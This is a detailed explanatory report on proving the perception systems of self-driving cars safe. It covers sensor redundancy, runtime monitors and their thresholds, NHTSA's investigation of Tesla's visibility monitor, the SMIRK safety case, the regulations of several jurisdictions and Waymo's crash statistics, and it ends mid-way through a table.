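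Models that use the same sensor are much less independent. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects. When both networks learned from the same images, the correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74. Changing the architecture made almost no difference. Training on separate images lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66.

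Even that improvement helped little, because the networks trained on separate images also made more errors. For the letters, the published figures imply that both networks were wrong about 6.5 per cent of the time, whether they were trained on the same images or separate ones. For the everyday objects, separate training raised the rate at which both were wrong from about 22 to 26 per cent. These were tiny networks with high error rates, so the figures don't apply to cars. Still, a developer who claims that two camera networks fail independently should have to demonstrate it.

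### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla argues that conflicting sensors add confusion. If the radar indicates an obstacle and the cameras show a clear road, the software has to choose which reading to use, and it may choose the wrong one.

A car with two sensors that brakes when either one reports an obstacle will react to the false detections of both. If it brakes only when both agree, it will miss any obstacle that either sensor misses. A car whose radar often reports false obstacles could well be safer without it, unless the software can tell when to ignore the radar. Cao and colleagues similarly warn that combined networks can introduce errors by relying on the weaker sensor in the wrong place.

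Removing a sensor ends the disagreement between sensors but doesn't correct the mistake that caused it. If the cameras miss a pedestrian whom lidar would have detected, a camera-only car has no conflict to resolve and drives on. In Cao and colleagues' data, 20.8 per cent of the pedestrians were found only by the lidar detector, and another 13.7 per cent only by the camera detector. With three sensors, a vote can also reduce both misses and false detections, provided the sensors are independent enough.

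Benchmark scores suggest that the confusion is manageable. The camera detector in that study had a mean average precision of 55.0 per cent and the lidar detector 65.5, while four networks that combine both sensors scored between 67.3 and 72.1. If the harm from conflicts outweighed the benefit of combining sensors, the combined networks should have scored below lidar alone. But an average over recorded scenes can hide rare conflicts that cause a crash. Tesla could argue that its camera networks learn from far more video, and better training may narrow the gap considerably, but it can't recover detail that glare or fog has kept out of every camera image. US regulators have investigated Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

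For a fair comparison, testers would put all the sensors on the same cars and run the best camera-only system alongside the best one that combines sensors. Only encounters in which exactly one system misses a pedestrian help to show which is better at detecting them. If one system accounts for twice as many of those misses as the other, about 70 such encounters would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The testers would also have to count false braking, which is the core of Tesla's objection, and include enough glare, fog and darkness to reveal failures the systems share. They would need a source other than the lidar under test to establish who was really there, or the labels would be biased towards the lidar. Comparing the crash rates of Tesla's and Waymo's fleets can't isolate the effect of the sensors, because the companies also differ in their software, maps and roads.

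A camera-only car would be harder to prove safe than one that also has lidar and radar, even if it were just as safe. Having several cameras protects against a broken lens, but darkness and glare affect them all, and they usually share a network. The developer therefore can't assume that their misses are independent and would need close to the full 30,000 clean encounters. A developer with separate camera, lidar and radar channels can start from a few hundred or a few thousand encounters per channel and focus the remaining effort on what could make the channels fail together.

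## Detecting unreliable perception during operation

Some perception failures will still occur on the road, because no developer can collect 30,000 clean encounters for every new version of the software. Cars therefore have runtime monitors, which check perception during use and trigger a fallback, such as slowing down, when perception seems unreliable.

In a factory, a monitor can be simple. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mobile robot that must not hit anyone. A laser measures the distance to any obstacle, and the monitor compares that distance with the robot's braking distance. A car that braked like this for every object would be nearly useless in traffic. It has to stop for a pedestrian but often only needs to slow down for a moving vehicle, and telling the two apart takes a trained model of the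 kind the monitor has to check. Most monitors for cars therefore rely on indirect signs that perception is failing.

### Signs of trouble

A blocked or blinded sensor is the easiest problem to measure. Dirt on a lens leaves a patch that stays still while the rest of the image moves. Glare drives many pixels to their maximum value, and fog lowers contrast and leaves fewer lidar echoes from distant objects. Software can check for all of these signs without recognising any objects. Deciding how much glare is too much is harder, because that depends on what the glare hides.

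A clear image can still show something the model never learned. Ferreira and colleagues describe a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose model was trained on the Cityscapes dataset. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so the model cannot label the dog correctly. An overturned truck belongs to a known class but looks unlike the trucks in the training data. A backup camera helps when the main one is dirty, but not in these two cases. To detect them, a monitor can measure how far the network's internal signals for a new image are from those for the training images.

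A perception system can handle an unfamiliar input safely, though, and still fail on a familiar one, so Ferreira and colleagues want researchers to judge monitors by how many wrong outputs they catch. Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at a threshold that flags 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs, which can be misleading. If half of the perception errors happen in familiar scenes, and the monitor flags only 5 per cent of those errors, it catches about half of all errors.

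The detector's own confidence takes the least computation to obtain, but a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer even if its calibration is good on average. Another method, which takes more computation, is to train several copies of the network and compare their answers. If five copies place a pedestrian between 29 and 31 metres away, the estimate is probably sound. A spread from 18 to 44 metres is a reason to slow down. But Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments showed that copies trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that the estimate is right.

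Comparing channels that differ in sensors or design reduces this problem, although comparing only two can show that one is wrong but not which one. In Aslam and colleagues' system, a hazard analysis determines how far a model may deviate before the system excludes it, and the system saves the raw data from each such case for engineers to study. Another monitor checks for objects unlike the training data, and the car switches from its learned models to the simpler lidar program when it finds one.

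A monitor can also check whether the output is physically possible. A pedestrian who moves five metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart would have to be travelling at 180 km/h, so at least one of the positions is wrong. A monitor can check labels in the same way, since a vehicle does not turn into a bicycle. In the Tempe crash, the software had reclassified the woman at least three times by 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car still had room to stop. A rule that triggered braking after three changes might have saved her, but nobody knows how often it would also have made the car brake unnecessarily. Such a rule works only on objects that are already being tracked, so it can't reveal a pedestrian whom the detector missed from the start.

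### Setting the threshold

Each of these signals needs a threshold at which the monitor raises an alarm. For unfamiliar inputs, the procedure could be:

1. Collect 999 scenes from the ODD that perception handled correctly and that nobody used for training.
2. Give each scene a score, such as the average distance between its internal signals and those of the ten most similar training images.
3. Sort the scores and set the threshold at the 990th smallest.
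4. During driving, calculate the same score for each new scene.
5. Raise an alarm if the score is above the threshold.

This threshold limits false alarms to 1 per cent. If a new scene comes from the same mix as the other 999 and perception handles it correctly, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of an alarm is at most 10 in 1,000. For *n* scenes and a permitted false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, counting from the lowest score.

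This ranking argument is the basis of conformal prediction, a family of methods that work with any model and any distribution of scores. The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of 999 scenes the engineer might have collected. With any one set, the actual false-alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5 and 1.7 per cent.

The guarantee does not cover the monitor's chance of catching a failure, so the engineer has to calibrate on recorded failures to guarantee that. With 99 recorded failures, setting the threshold at their tenth-lowest score gives at least a 90 per cent chance of catching the next one. But if perception fails once in 10,000 encounters, collecting 99 failures takes about a million encounters, and a threshold that low may set off alarms constantly.

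Developers can also use conformal prediction to put a margin around a measurement. Suppose an engineer checks the estimated distances of 999 pedestrians and finds that the 950th smallest error is 1.2 metres. A margin of 1.2 metres either side of the estimate will contain the true distance for at least 95 per cent of new pedestrians, and the planner can brake as if each pedestrian were at the near end of the margin. A less accurate detector needs a wider margin for the same guarantee, and the method gives no margin for pedestrians the detector misses.

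The guarantee holds only if the new scenes and the calibration scenes are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probabilities. It is also an average over conditions. If 2 per cent of encounters happen in low sun, the margin could hold for 96 per cent of pedestrians in ordinary light but only 46 per cent in low sun. On a winter commute with half the encounters in low sun, it would hold for 71 per cent of pedestrians.

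Moving to a new city or replacing a camera also voids the guarantee, as does retraining the detector, because the old scores came from the previous version. Engineers can calibrate separately for low sun if the car can detect it, but not for conditions they have never recorded, where a monitor would be most useful.

### The price of false alarms

Suppose perception fails in 1 of 10,000 encounters, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the failures but also raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the encounters that perception handles correctly. In a million encounters, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 failures and raises 9,999 false alarms, or about 110 needless interventions for each failure caught.

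Whether that is acceptable depends on what the car does after an alarm. In the earlier example of false braking, one in 100 false emergency stops led to a rear-end collision. If every alarm triggers an emergency stop, the monitor prevents at most 90 collisions and causes about 100. A higher threshold would miss more failures but raise fewer false alarms. The table gives results per million encounters, with invented rates for two higher thresholds.

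| Failures caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms per failure caught | Collisions prevented, at most | Collisions caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 111 | 90 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 14 | 70 | 10 |
| 40% | 0.01% | 2.5 | 40 | 1 |

The middle setting is best if all collisions count equally. But if the car only slowed down gently, and one needless slowdown in 10,000 led to a collision, the most sensitive setting would cause about one collision. That setting would then be best, as long as slowing down gently still prevented most of the 90.

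Some field evidence indicates that needless braking is often harmless. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an inquiry into unexpected deceleration in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). But those cars had drivers who could press the accelerator.

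The unit of a false-alarm rate also matters. A monitor that checks ten frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a rate of 1 per cent per check would mean 360 false alarms an hour. Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring the signal to persist before the car reacts, but at 50 km/h the car travels almost 14 metres during each second of waiting.

It is also hard to prove that a monitor catches 90 per cent of failures. Even if it catches every failure in the test, the tester needs 29 failures for 95 per cent confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three. At one failure in 10,000 encounters, that takes about 290,000 encounters. Testers can collect failures faster by adding artificial faults to recordings, but the result then applies only to the faults they thought of.

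### Slowing, handing over and stopping

Slowing down is the mildest fallback and often the best one. With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car at 100 km/h needs 78 metres to stop. If fog halves its detection range to 39 metres, it can still stop in time from 68 km/h on a dry road, or from 50 km/h on a slippery one. To choose a safe speed, the car needs an estimate of how far it can still detect obstacles, which a simple alarm doesn't provide.

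Handing control to a person takes time. If a driver needs ten seconds to look up and take over, a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in that time, and perception has to keep working throughout. A handover is therefore suitable when rain is gradually getting heavier, but not when a camera suddenly fails.

A robotaxi has no driver, so in Aslam and colleagues' design, a remote operator handles problems that the car can't resolve. The operator receives the car's camera images and lidar data, and can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. If the cameras are blinded, an operator who depends on them may not see much more than the car did.

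If nothing else works, the car has to stop by itself, preferably off the road. Engineers call this a minimal-risk manoeuvre, although the remaining risk can be considerable. To pull over, the car has to perceive the next lane and the hard shoulder, which it may no longer be able to do. Stopping in its own lane requires less perception but makes the car an obstacle to the traffic behind it.

Two fatal crashes in 2025 illustrate that danger. On the evening of 6 October, a Tesla Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A heavy truck tried to avoid it but clipped its rear and pushed it into a second truck, killing the Tesla's driver. Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup ran into the back of another stationary Model 3 on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, and the Tesla's driver also died.

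Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, was the first to publicly link the Florida crash to driver assistance, by matching it to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA. The filings for both crashes, described in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), record driver assistance as "verified engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla blacked out its account of what happened, which software the car was running, and whether the system was meant to be used on that road.

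The public parts of the filings don't explain why the cars stopped. Lambert attributes the stops to the engaged system, which goes further than the evidence. The software may have braked for something that wasn't there, or stopped because the driver had become unresponsive. The driver may also have stopped the car, since the reporting rule covers any system that was engaged within 30 seconds of the impact. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the redactions keep other developers from learning which one applies. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November on further cases with redacted records.

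### The investigation of Tesla's camera monitor

A US investigation, EA26002, gives an unusually detailed view of a monitor in everyday use. It concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone. FSD is a Level 2 system, so a driver must supervise it constantly. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

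NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. It had identified nine such crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian in November 2023, by the time it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million cars, and this stage is often the last before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

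The alleged defect is in the monitor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that in the crashes it reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or did not alert the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more such crashes, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The detector and its monitor thus failed together, a particular risk when both depend on the same cameras.

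Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a poor detection rate, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 70 per cent. The sample may also be unfairly hard, because it leaves out any failure that the old monitor caught in time. On the other hand, the timing suggests that Tesla designed the update with at least one of these crashes in mind.

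According to the document closing NHTSA's preliminary evaluation, Tesla has also announced a technique called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. Even if it does, it would not solve the problem of fog and dust. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the update to the monitor or which cars had it. It also suspected that the count of nine was too low, because Tesla had described gaps in its data and labels that prevented a uniform search for such crashes. The agency is examining six more incidents.

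NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, puts 24 questions to Tesla. Several concern the trade-off between missed failures and false alarms. The agency wants the thresholds for two versions of the monitor, with counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. It also wants to know whether changes that reduced needless braking in poor visibility caused the system to miss more real hazards. Another question is about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents.

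FSD relies on its driver to take over when it fails, so a correct alarm is useless if the driver overlooks it or has no time to react. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA asks what studies supported this. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. It also asks Tesla whether 15 public statements are accurate, including that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, had already warned Tesla in 2025 that a planned function could encourage drivers to rely on the system too much.

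Nine crashes do not show how often the monitor fails, and NHTSA has raised concerns but has not yet concluded that there is a defect. But the same failures would be more serious in a driverless car, which would have no driver to notice the fog.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of those answers, including the ones on the individual crashes, "Radar Saves Us" and the changes to reduce false braking. As of early December 2026, the investigation appears to still be open, with no recall announced.

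## Writing and judging the safety case

The safety case has to connect the requirements, test results and monitors to the conclusion that the machine is safe enough for its stated use. It does this in explicit steps, so that a reader who doubts the conclusion can find the step that fails.

### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "this system misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test log. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it usually relies on unproven assumptions. If a developer stages 37,000 pedestrian encounters on a test track without a miss, the log is good evidence of how the system performs on the track. It supports a claim about the road only if the staged pedestrians vary as real ones do, so the developer has to state and defend that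 assumption.

The table outlines a case for a car that drives at up to 50 km/h in one town, using figures from the earlier examples. The top claim is that missed pedestrians will cause at most one collision per 10 million hours.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing 1 in 10,000 pedestrians keeps collisions within the limit | Stopping distances; recordings in which a pedestrian enters the car's path once per 1,000 hours | A new street market makes encounters ten times as frequent |
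| The test encounters represent the town | Counts for each condition, on streets absent from the training data; labels checked by a second team | No road worker in reflective strips appears in them |
| The current software misses at most 1 in 10,000 | 37,000 staged encounters without a late detection | Engineers retrained the model halfway through the test |
| No known circumstance pushes collisions above the limit | A search in simulation, with the failures reproduced on a track | The simulator cannot draw low sun on a wet road |
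| The car slows down when it cannot see well | Measured rates of missed failures and false alarms for the monitor | Glare blinds the one camera that both the detector and the monitor use |

The top claim depends on all five supporting claims. If the market opened, the same miss rate would allow one collision per million hours, even though every test result would still be correct.

Older safety cases often use Goal Structuring Notation, which draws claims and evidence as a tree. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out that such a diagram organises an argument but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and that companies sometimes draw it after they have made the decisions. The paper describes Assurance 2.0, a method in which the developer writes reasons to doubt a claim,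 called defeaters, into the case and either answers each one or openly accepts it as a remaining risk. Recording defeaters is a sensible precaution because the people who write a safety case usually want to release the product.

### AMLAS and the SMIRK brake

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied this method to an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians, and published the whole safety case with the code and data.

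SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether the image resembles the training data. If it does, the car brakes as hard as it can. The deliberately narrow ODD covers a rural road on a clear day at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

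AMLAS has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide which safety requirements the learned component must satisfy. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into measurable targets. SMIRK may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
3. **Data.** They specify relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, and collect separate sets for development, internal tests and final verification. SMIRK's data show eight simulated people, each making 616 different movements, with different people in each set.
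4. **Learning.** They train the model, record their choices and check it on the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** Testers measure its performance on data that had no influence on training. For SMIRK, engineers from a company that had not developed the model did this.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers put the model into the complete system and test that. SMIRK faced 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with simple shapes, such as cones.

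Each stage ends with a written argument, and the full method produces 34 documents or other items of evidence. The table gives SMIRK's main verification results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
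| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK met its limit on false detections only with the anomaly detector, but adding the detector made misses within 50 metres about 18 times as common. SMIRK also failed the written requirement that 99 per cent of sequences contain no more than one miss, because 2.3 per cent contained more. Borg and colleagues concluded that it met every requirement, but they applied a limit of 3 per cent instead of 1 per cent when they reported this result.

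### Reviewing SMIRK

A reviewer looks for evidence that would defeat each claim. For example, SMIRK is required to detect pedestrians whatever they look like, but the verification data contain only three people: a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker. According to the published counts, the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of these were images of the road worker. Each person appears in about 29,000 images at that distance, so SMIRK missed the road worker in about 9 per cent of his images, above the 7 per cent limit.

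Borg and colleagues checked the limit separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but the problem with the road worker did not show up in the average. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single mistake could stop it from braking for the road worker at all. It braked in all four listed scenarios that included him, but four successes are weak evidence against a failure that affects one image in eleven.

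The next check is whether the test conditions match the ODD. SMIRK's ODD allows the car to travel at 70 km/h, but the car was stationary in all the recordings used to train and verify the detector. Only the tests of the complete system included a moving car. Borg and colleagues meant their 25 pedestrian scenarios to cover every pair of factor values, but 25 scenarios cannot cover even the 30 pairings of six people with five walking directions.

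Only one of the 25 scenarios has someone moving straight toward the car. She starts 20 metres away and runs at 3 metres per second, while the car approaches at 16.00 metres per second. The car hits her at 15.99 metres per second, but the test counted as a pass because its criterion was that SMIRK start braking. With the half-second delay and the braking assumed for the earlier stopping distances, the car would have slowed to about 12 metres per second, so a reviewer should ask why the car with SMIRK hardly slowed.

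Who chose the data also matters. Having another company verify the detector was good practice, and the tests used people the model had not seen in training, except that four of the 25 scenarios used someone from the training data. But all the people came from the same simulator's catalogue. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their non-pedestrian examples vary very little, because nothing appears in the simulated scenes unless somebody adds it.

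A reviewer should trace every assumption of independence back to a measurement. SMIRK brakes only when radar and camera both respond, which helps to prevent false braking but means that it won't brake if either sensor misses a pedestrian. If each missed 1 per cent of pedestrians independently, SMIRK would fail to brake for about 2 per cent. The simulator gives every pedestrian the same radar signature, so the tests can't show whether the radar misses children more often than adults, or whether it tends to miss the same people as the camera. Borg and colleagues list this as a limitation.

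They also report that the anomaly detector was too unreliable to use within 10 metres, and that SMIRK performed worse on people who were only partly in the picture. It missed the person in 226 of 1,031 such images in the verification data.

The 7 per cent limit has little support. Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent detection target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed that SMIRK could reach it, which shows that the target is achievable but not that it is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues left this gap in AMLAS on purpose. They assume that the requirements given to the learned component are correct, and leave the proof to the safety case for the whole system. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues argue that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do nothing about false braking, an argument that would not work for a driverless car.

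Borg and colleagues built SMIRK to demonstrate the method, and they warn that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Outsiders can find these problems only because the team published so much. The team writes that its industrial partners were very reluctant to put their names on anything that might suggest liability, which helps explain why so few complete safety cases are public.

### Other weak arguments

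A mileage total without a software version or an ODD is a warning sign, because it may combine evidence about different systems and conditions. "All tests passed" means little until the reviewer knows what would have counted as a failure, as SMIRK's head-on collision shows. If a developer reports that a search found no failures but doesn't list what the search could vary, the reviewer can't tell whether the search could have found any. Some developers cite compliance with a standard as proof of low risk, although compliance mostly shows which activities they carried out.

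Assumptions can also get lost when people copy a result from one document to another. In BMW's three-sensor example, Werling and colleagues state that they assume the sensors fail independently because the sensors work on different principles, and they call this a first analysis. If a safety case gave the resulting failure rate without stating this assumption, its readers would not know that a hundredfold reduction in the test data needed depends on it.

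### What ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 add

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the car industry's two main safety standards to AI. According to Chen and colleagues, it requires developers to identify hazards specific to the AI component and define the component's boundaries. Developers must also validate the quality and coverage of the training and test data, monitor the component in use and learn from field data. Werling and colleagues observe that this moves the focus of safety work from code to data and tools. In the pedestrian case, for example, a reviewer could ask for evidence about the labelling software as well as the detector.

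Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the targets for the AI component already exist. A defender could reply that the older standards are meant to be used to derive them. Abbaspour and colleagues treat ISO/PAS 8800 as a complement to those standards, and derive test targets for each type of scenario from an overall limit under ISO 21448. This division of work is reasonable, but it helps only if the developer can derive the targets, and BMW needed its own framework to do so.

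UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case for the complete product and lists many topics that the case must address or justify leaving out. For perception, these include sensor limits, wrong classifications and gaps in the training data. An independent assessor must check the case, though the assessor may work for the developer. UL 4600 doesn't set a maximum miss rate or prescribe a particular test.

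Critics can fairly object that two companies could comply with UL 4600 while accepting very different risks, and that its long lists encourage people to tick boxes. Defenders reply that a fixed miss rate would make no sense for products as different as a delivery robot and a lorry, and that the lists make developers consider hazards they would otherwise forget. Both sides seem right, so a certificate of compliance is less informative than the safety case itself.

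In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report on a 2024 seminar of safety experts co-organised by Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600. They note that industries still have no standard way to structure or use a safety case. Some researchers want cases that a computer can evaluate automatically whenever the software changes, while others see them mainly as a way for people to communicate. Troubitsyna and colleagues also call a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction, because only a whole system can be safe or unsafe. A safety case for a learned component, such as SMIRK's, can therefore support a claim that the whole car is safe but can't establish it alone.

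End-to-end models are harder to fit into any of these schemes. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at Wayve, argue that developers can't rely on standards alone because validated standards for these models are lacking. In their proposed template, developers divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, then check each step for problems with people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Such a template makes it harder to forget a topic, but filling it in does not prove that the list of hazards is complete.

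### Who has to be convinced

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. They don't need federal approval for a driverless car's perception system before release, and federal vehicle standards set no maximum miss rate. Some states, including California, require permits. NHTSA can investigate after release, as it is doing with Tesla. It is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, and the proposed topics include safety cases, according to GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of vehicle regulation documents. The agency is due to accept comments until 31 July 2027.

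The EU requires approval under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force in a version consolidated on 24 March 2026. An approval authority or its technical service assesses the manufacturer's evidence. The original text covers automated valet parking and fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route. Its definition of operational safety includes hazards from missed and false detections, and from fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. The text also gives low sun glaring into cameras as an example of a critical scenario. Its definitions include no general miss rate, so the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is no riskier than a human-driven one in comparable service. Member states can still regulate where approved vehicles operate.

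The UN adopted two sets of rules in June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), the contracting parties have six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object, so it is not in force in December 2026. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it takes effect only where a country writes it into its own law. Some news reports nevertheless gave the impression that both would simply take effect in January 2027.

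Under both instruments, the manufacturer must support its safety case with an audited safety management system and with virtual, track and road tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the relevant authority reviews the case, which must meet the competent-driver standard. The case has to cover the entire driving task, including perception, but there is no separate pass mark for a detector.

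China is writing more detailed rules. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported in June that a mandatory national standard would add technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, where Level 4 means driving without any human to fall back on. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported that the draft was complete, was going through approval and included standardised test scenarios. Such scenarios would make results easier to compare, but manufacturers could tune their systems to pass them.

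The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. In 2025 the government said it would fully implement the act in the second half of 2027.

| Jurisdiction | Who judges the evidence before release | Status in December 2026 | What the rules require of perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer, plus some states | Self-certification in force; new guidance in preparation | No federal miss rate |
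| EU | An approval authority | In force | Control of risks from missed and false detections |
| UN Regulation 185 | An approval authority | Not in force before late January 2027 | Evidence within the case for the whole driving task |
| China | The government | National standard in the approval procedure as of June | Standardised scenarios, in the draft |
| UK | The government | Act passed but not fully implemented | Safe and legal driving, with no separate miss rate in the act |

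Approval gives an outsider the chance to reject a weak case before anyone gets hurt, whereas under self-certification the first outside review may come after a crash. But an approval authority depends largely on evidence that the manufacturer chose, and it needs enough expertise to notice what is missing. GlobalAutoRegs lists a UK paper from September 2026 which found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions, and some assessment instructions have no matching requirement. A manufacturer and an authority could therefore disagree about what counts as proof.

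Regulators are also still working out how to assess end-to-end models. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group first identify the problems these models raise, such as failures that are hard to reproduce or trace to a cause, and then consider changing the rules. For now, the developer of an end-to-end model has to make the same kind of safety case as other developers, but with fewer intermediate outputs as evidence.

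## Releasing the system and learning from the field

A safety case written before release is partly a prediction about what will happen on the road. Developers test that prediction by releasing the system in stages, exposing few people to its faults until evidence justifies the next stage. Waymo's staged release has shown that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but it has also let faults through. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls for failures discovered on public roads.

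### From silent running to wide use

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a person drives while the software processes the car's sensor data without controlling the car. Engineers record what the software would have done. If the driver brakes hard when the software would have carried on, the software may have failed, for example by missing a child, although drivers sometimes brake for no good reason.

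Engineers can also use later frames to check earlier ones. If the software first reports a pedestrian at 15 metres, she was almost certainly there a second earlier too, so engineers can trace her path backwards and find late detections without human labels. This method can't find pedestrians the software never detects, so annotators still have to search a sample of the recordings for them.

Silent running is the cheapest way to collect many encounters. The 30,000 clean pedestrian encounters in the earlier example take 30 million hours of driving. A million customers' cars, each driven an hour a day, would cover that in a month, but they would need the same sensors as the driverless car. Silent running is an open-loop test, so it can't show what would happen if the software braked or swerved.

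Once perception meets its requirements in each condition of the ODD, the developer can let the software drive with a trained specialist ready to take over. Because a takeover changes what happens next, engineers simulate the following few seconds to estimate whether the car would have crashed without it. Counting takeovers is a poor substitute because nervous specialists take over more often than relaxed ones. Supervision also doesn't prevent every crash. The operator in Tempe was looking at her phone, and investigation EA26002 concerns crashes that Tesla drivers did not prevent while supervising.

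The developer can remove the specialist in a small area once the upper bound on the estimated crash rate there is below the risk limit and the monitors and fallbacks have worked in supervised driving. Waymo operates in 15 US cities and expands through closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

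A calculation gives a rough idea of how quickly to expand. Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a particular kind of failure. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, the chance of driving another *m* miles without one is *n*/(*n* + *m*). That is 50 per cent if *m* equals *n*, and 10 per cent if *m* is nine times *n*. A developer who expands that much in one step should expect failures that the smaller fleet never had, even on the same kinds of road. Smaller steps don't prevent these failures, but they give engineers time to react before many cars have repeated them.

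Only miles on which the failure could have occurred count towards *n*. A hundred million miles on city streets provide almost no evidence about closed motorway lanes, so a developer that adds motorways to the ODD has to start the count again for that hazard. The developer should also decide in advance which findings would send the system back a stage. Waymo has moved back a stage twice on freeways in 2026.

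### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 with nobody at the wheel. About 92 million were in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways, and adjusts it to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

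Waymo had 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, regardless of fault, which is 82 per cent lower than the benchmark of 3.77. The table gives the main crash types, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Injury-causing crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
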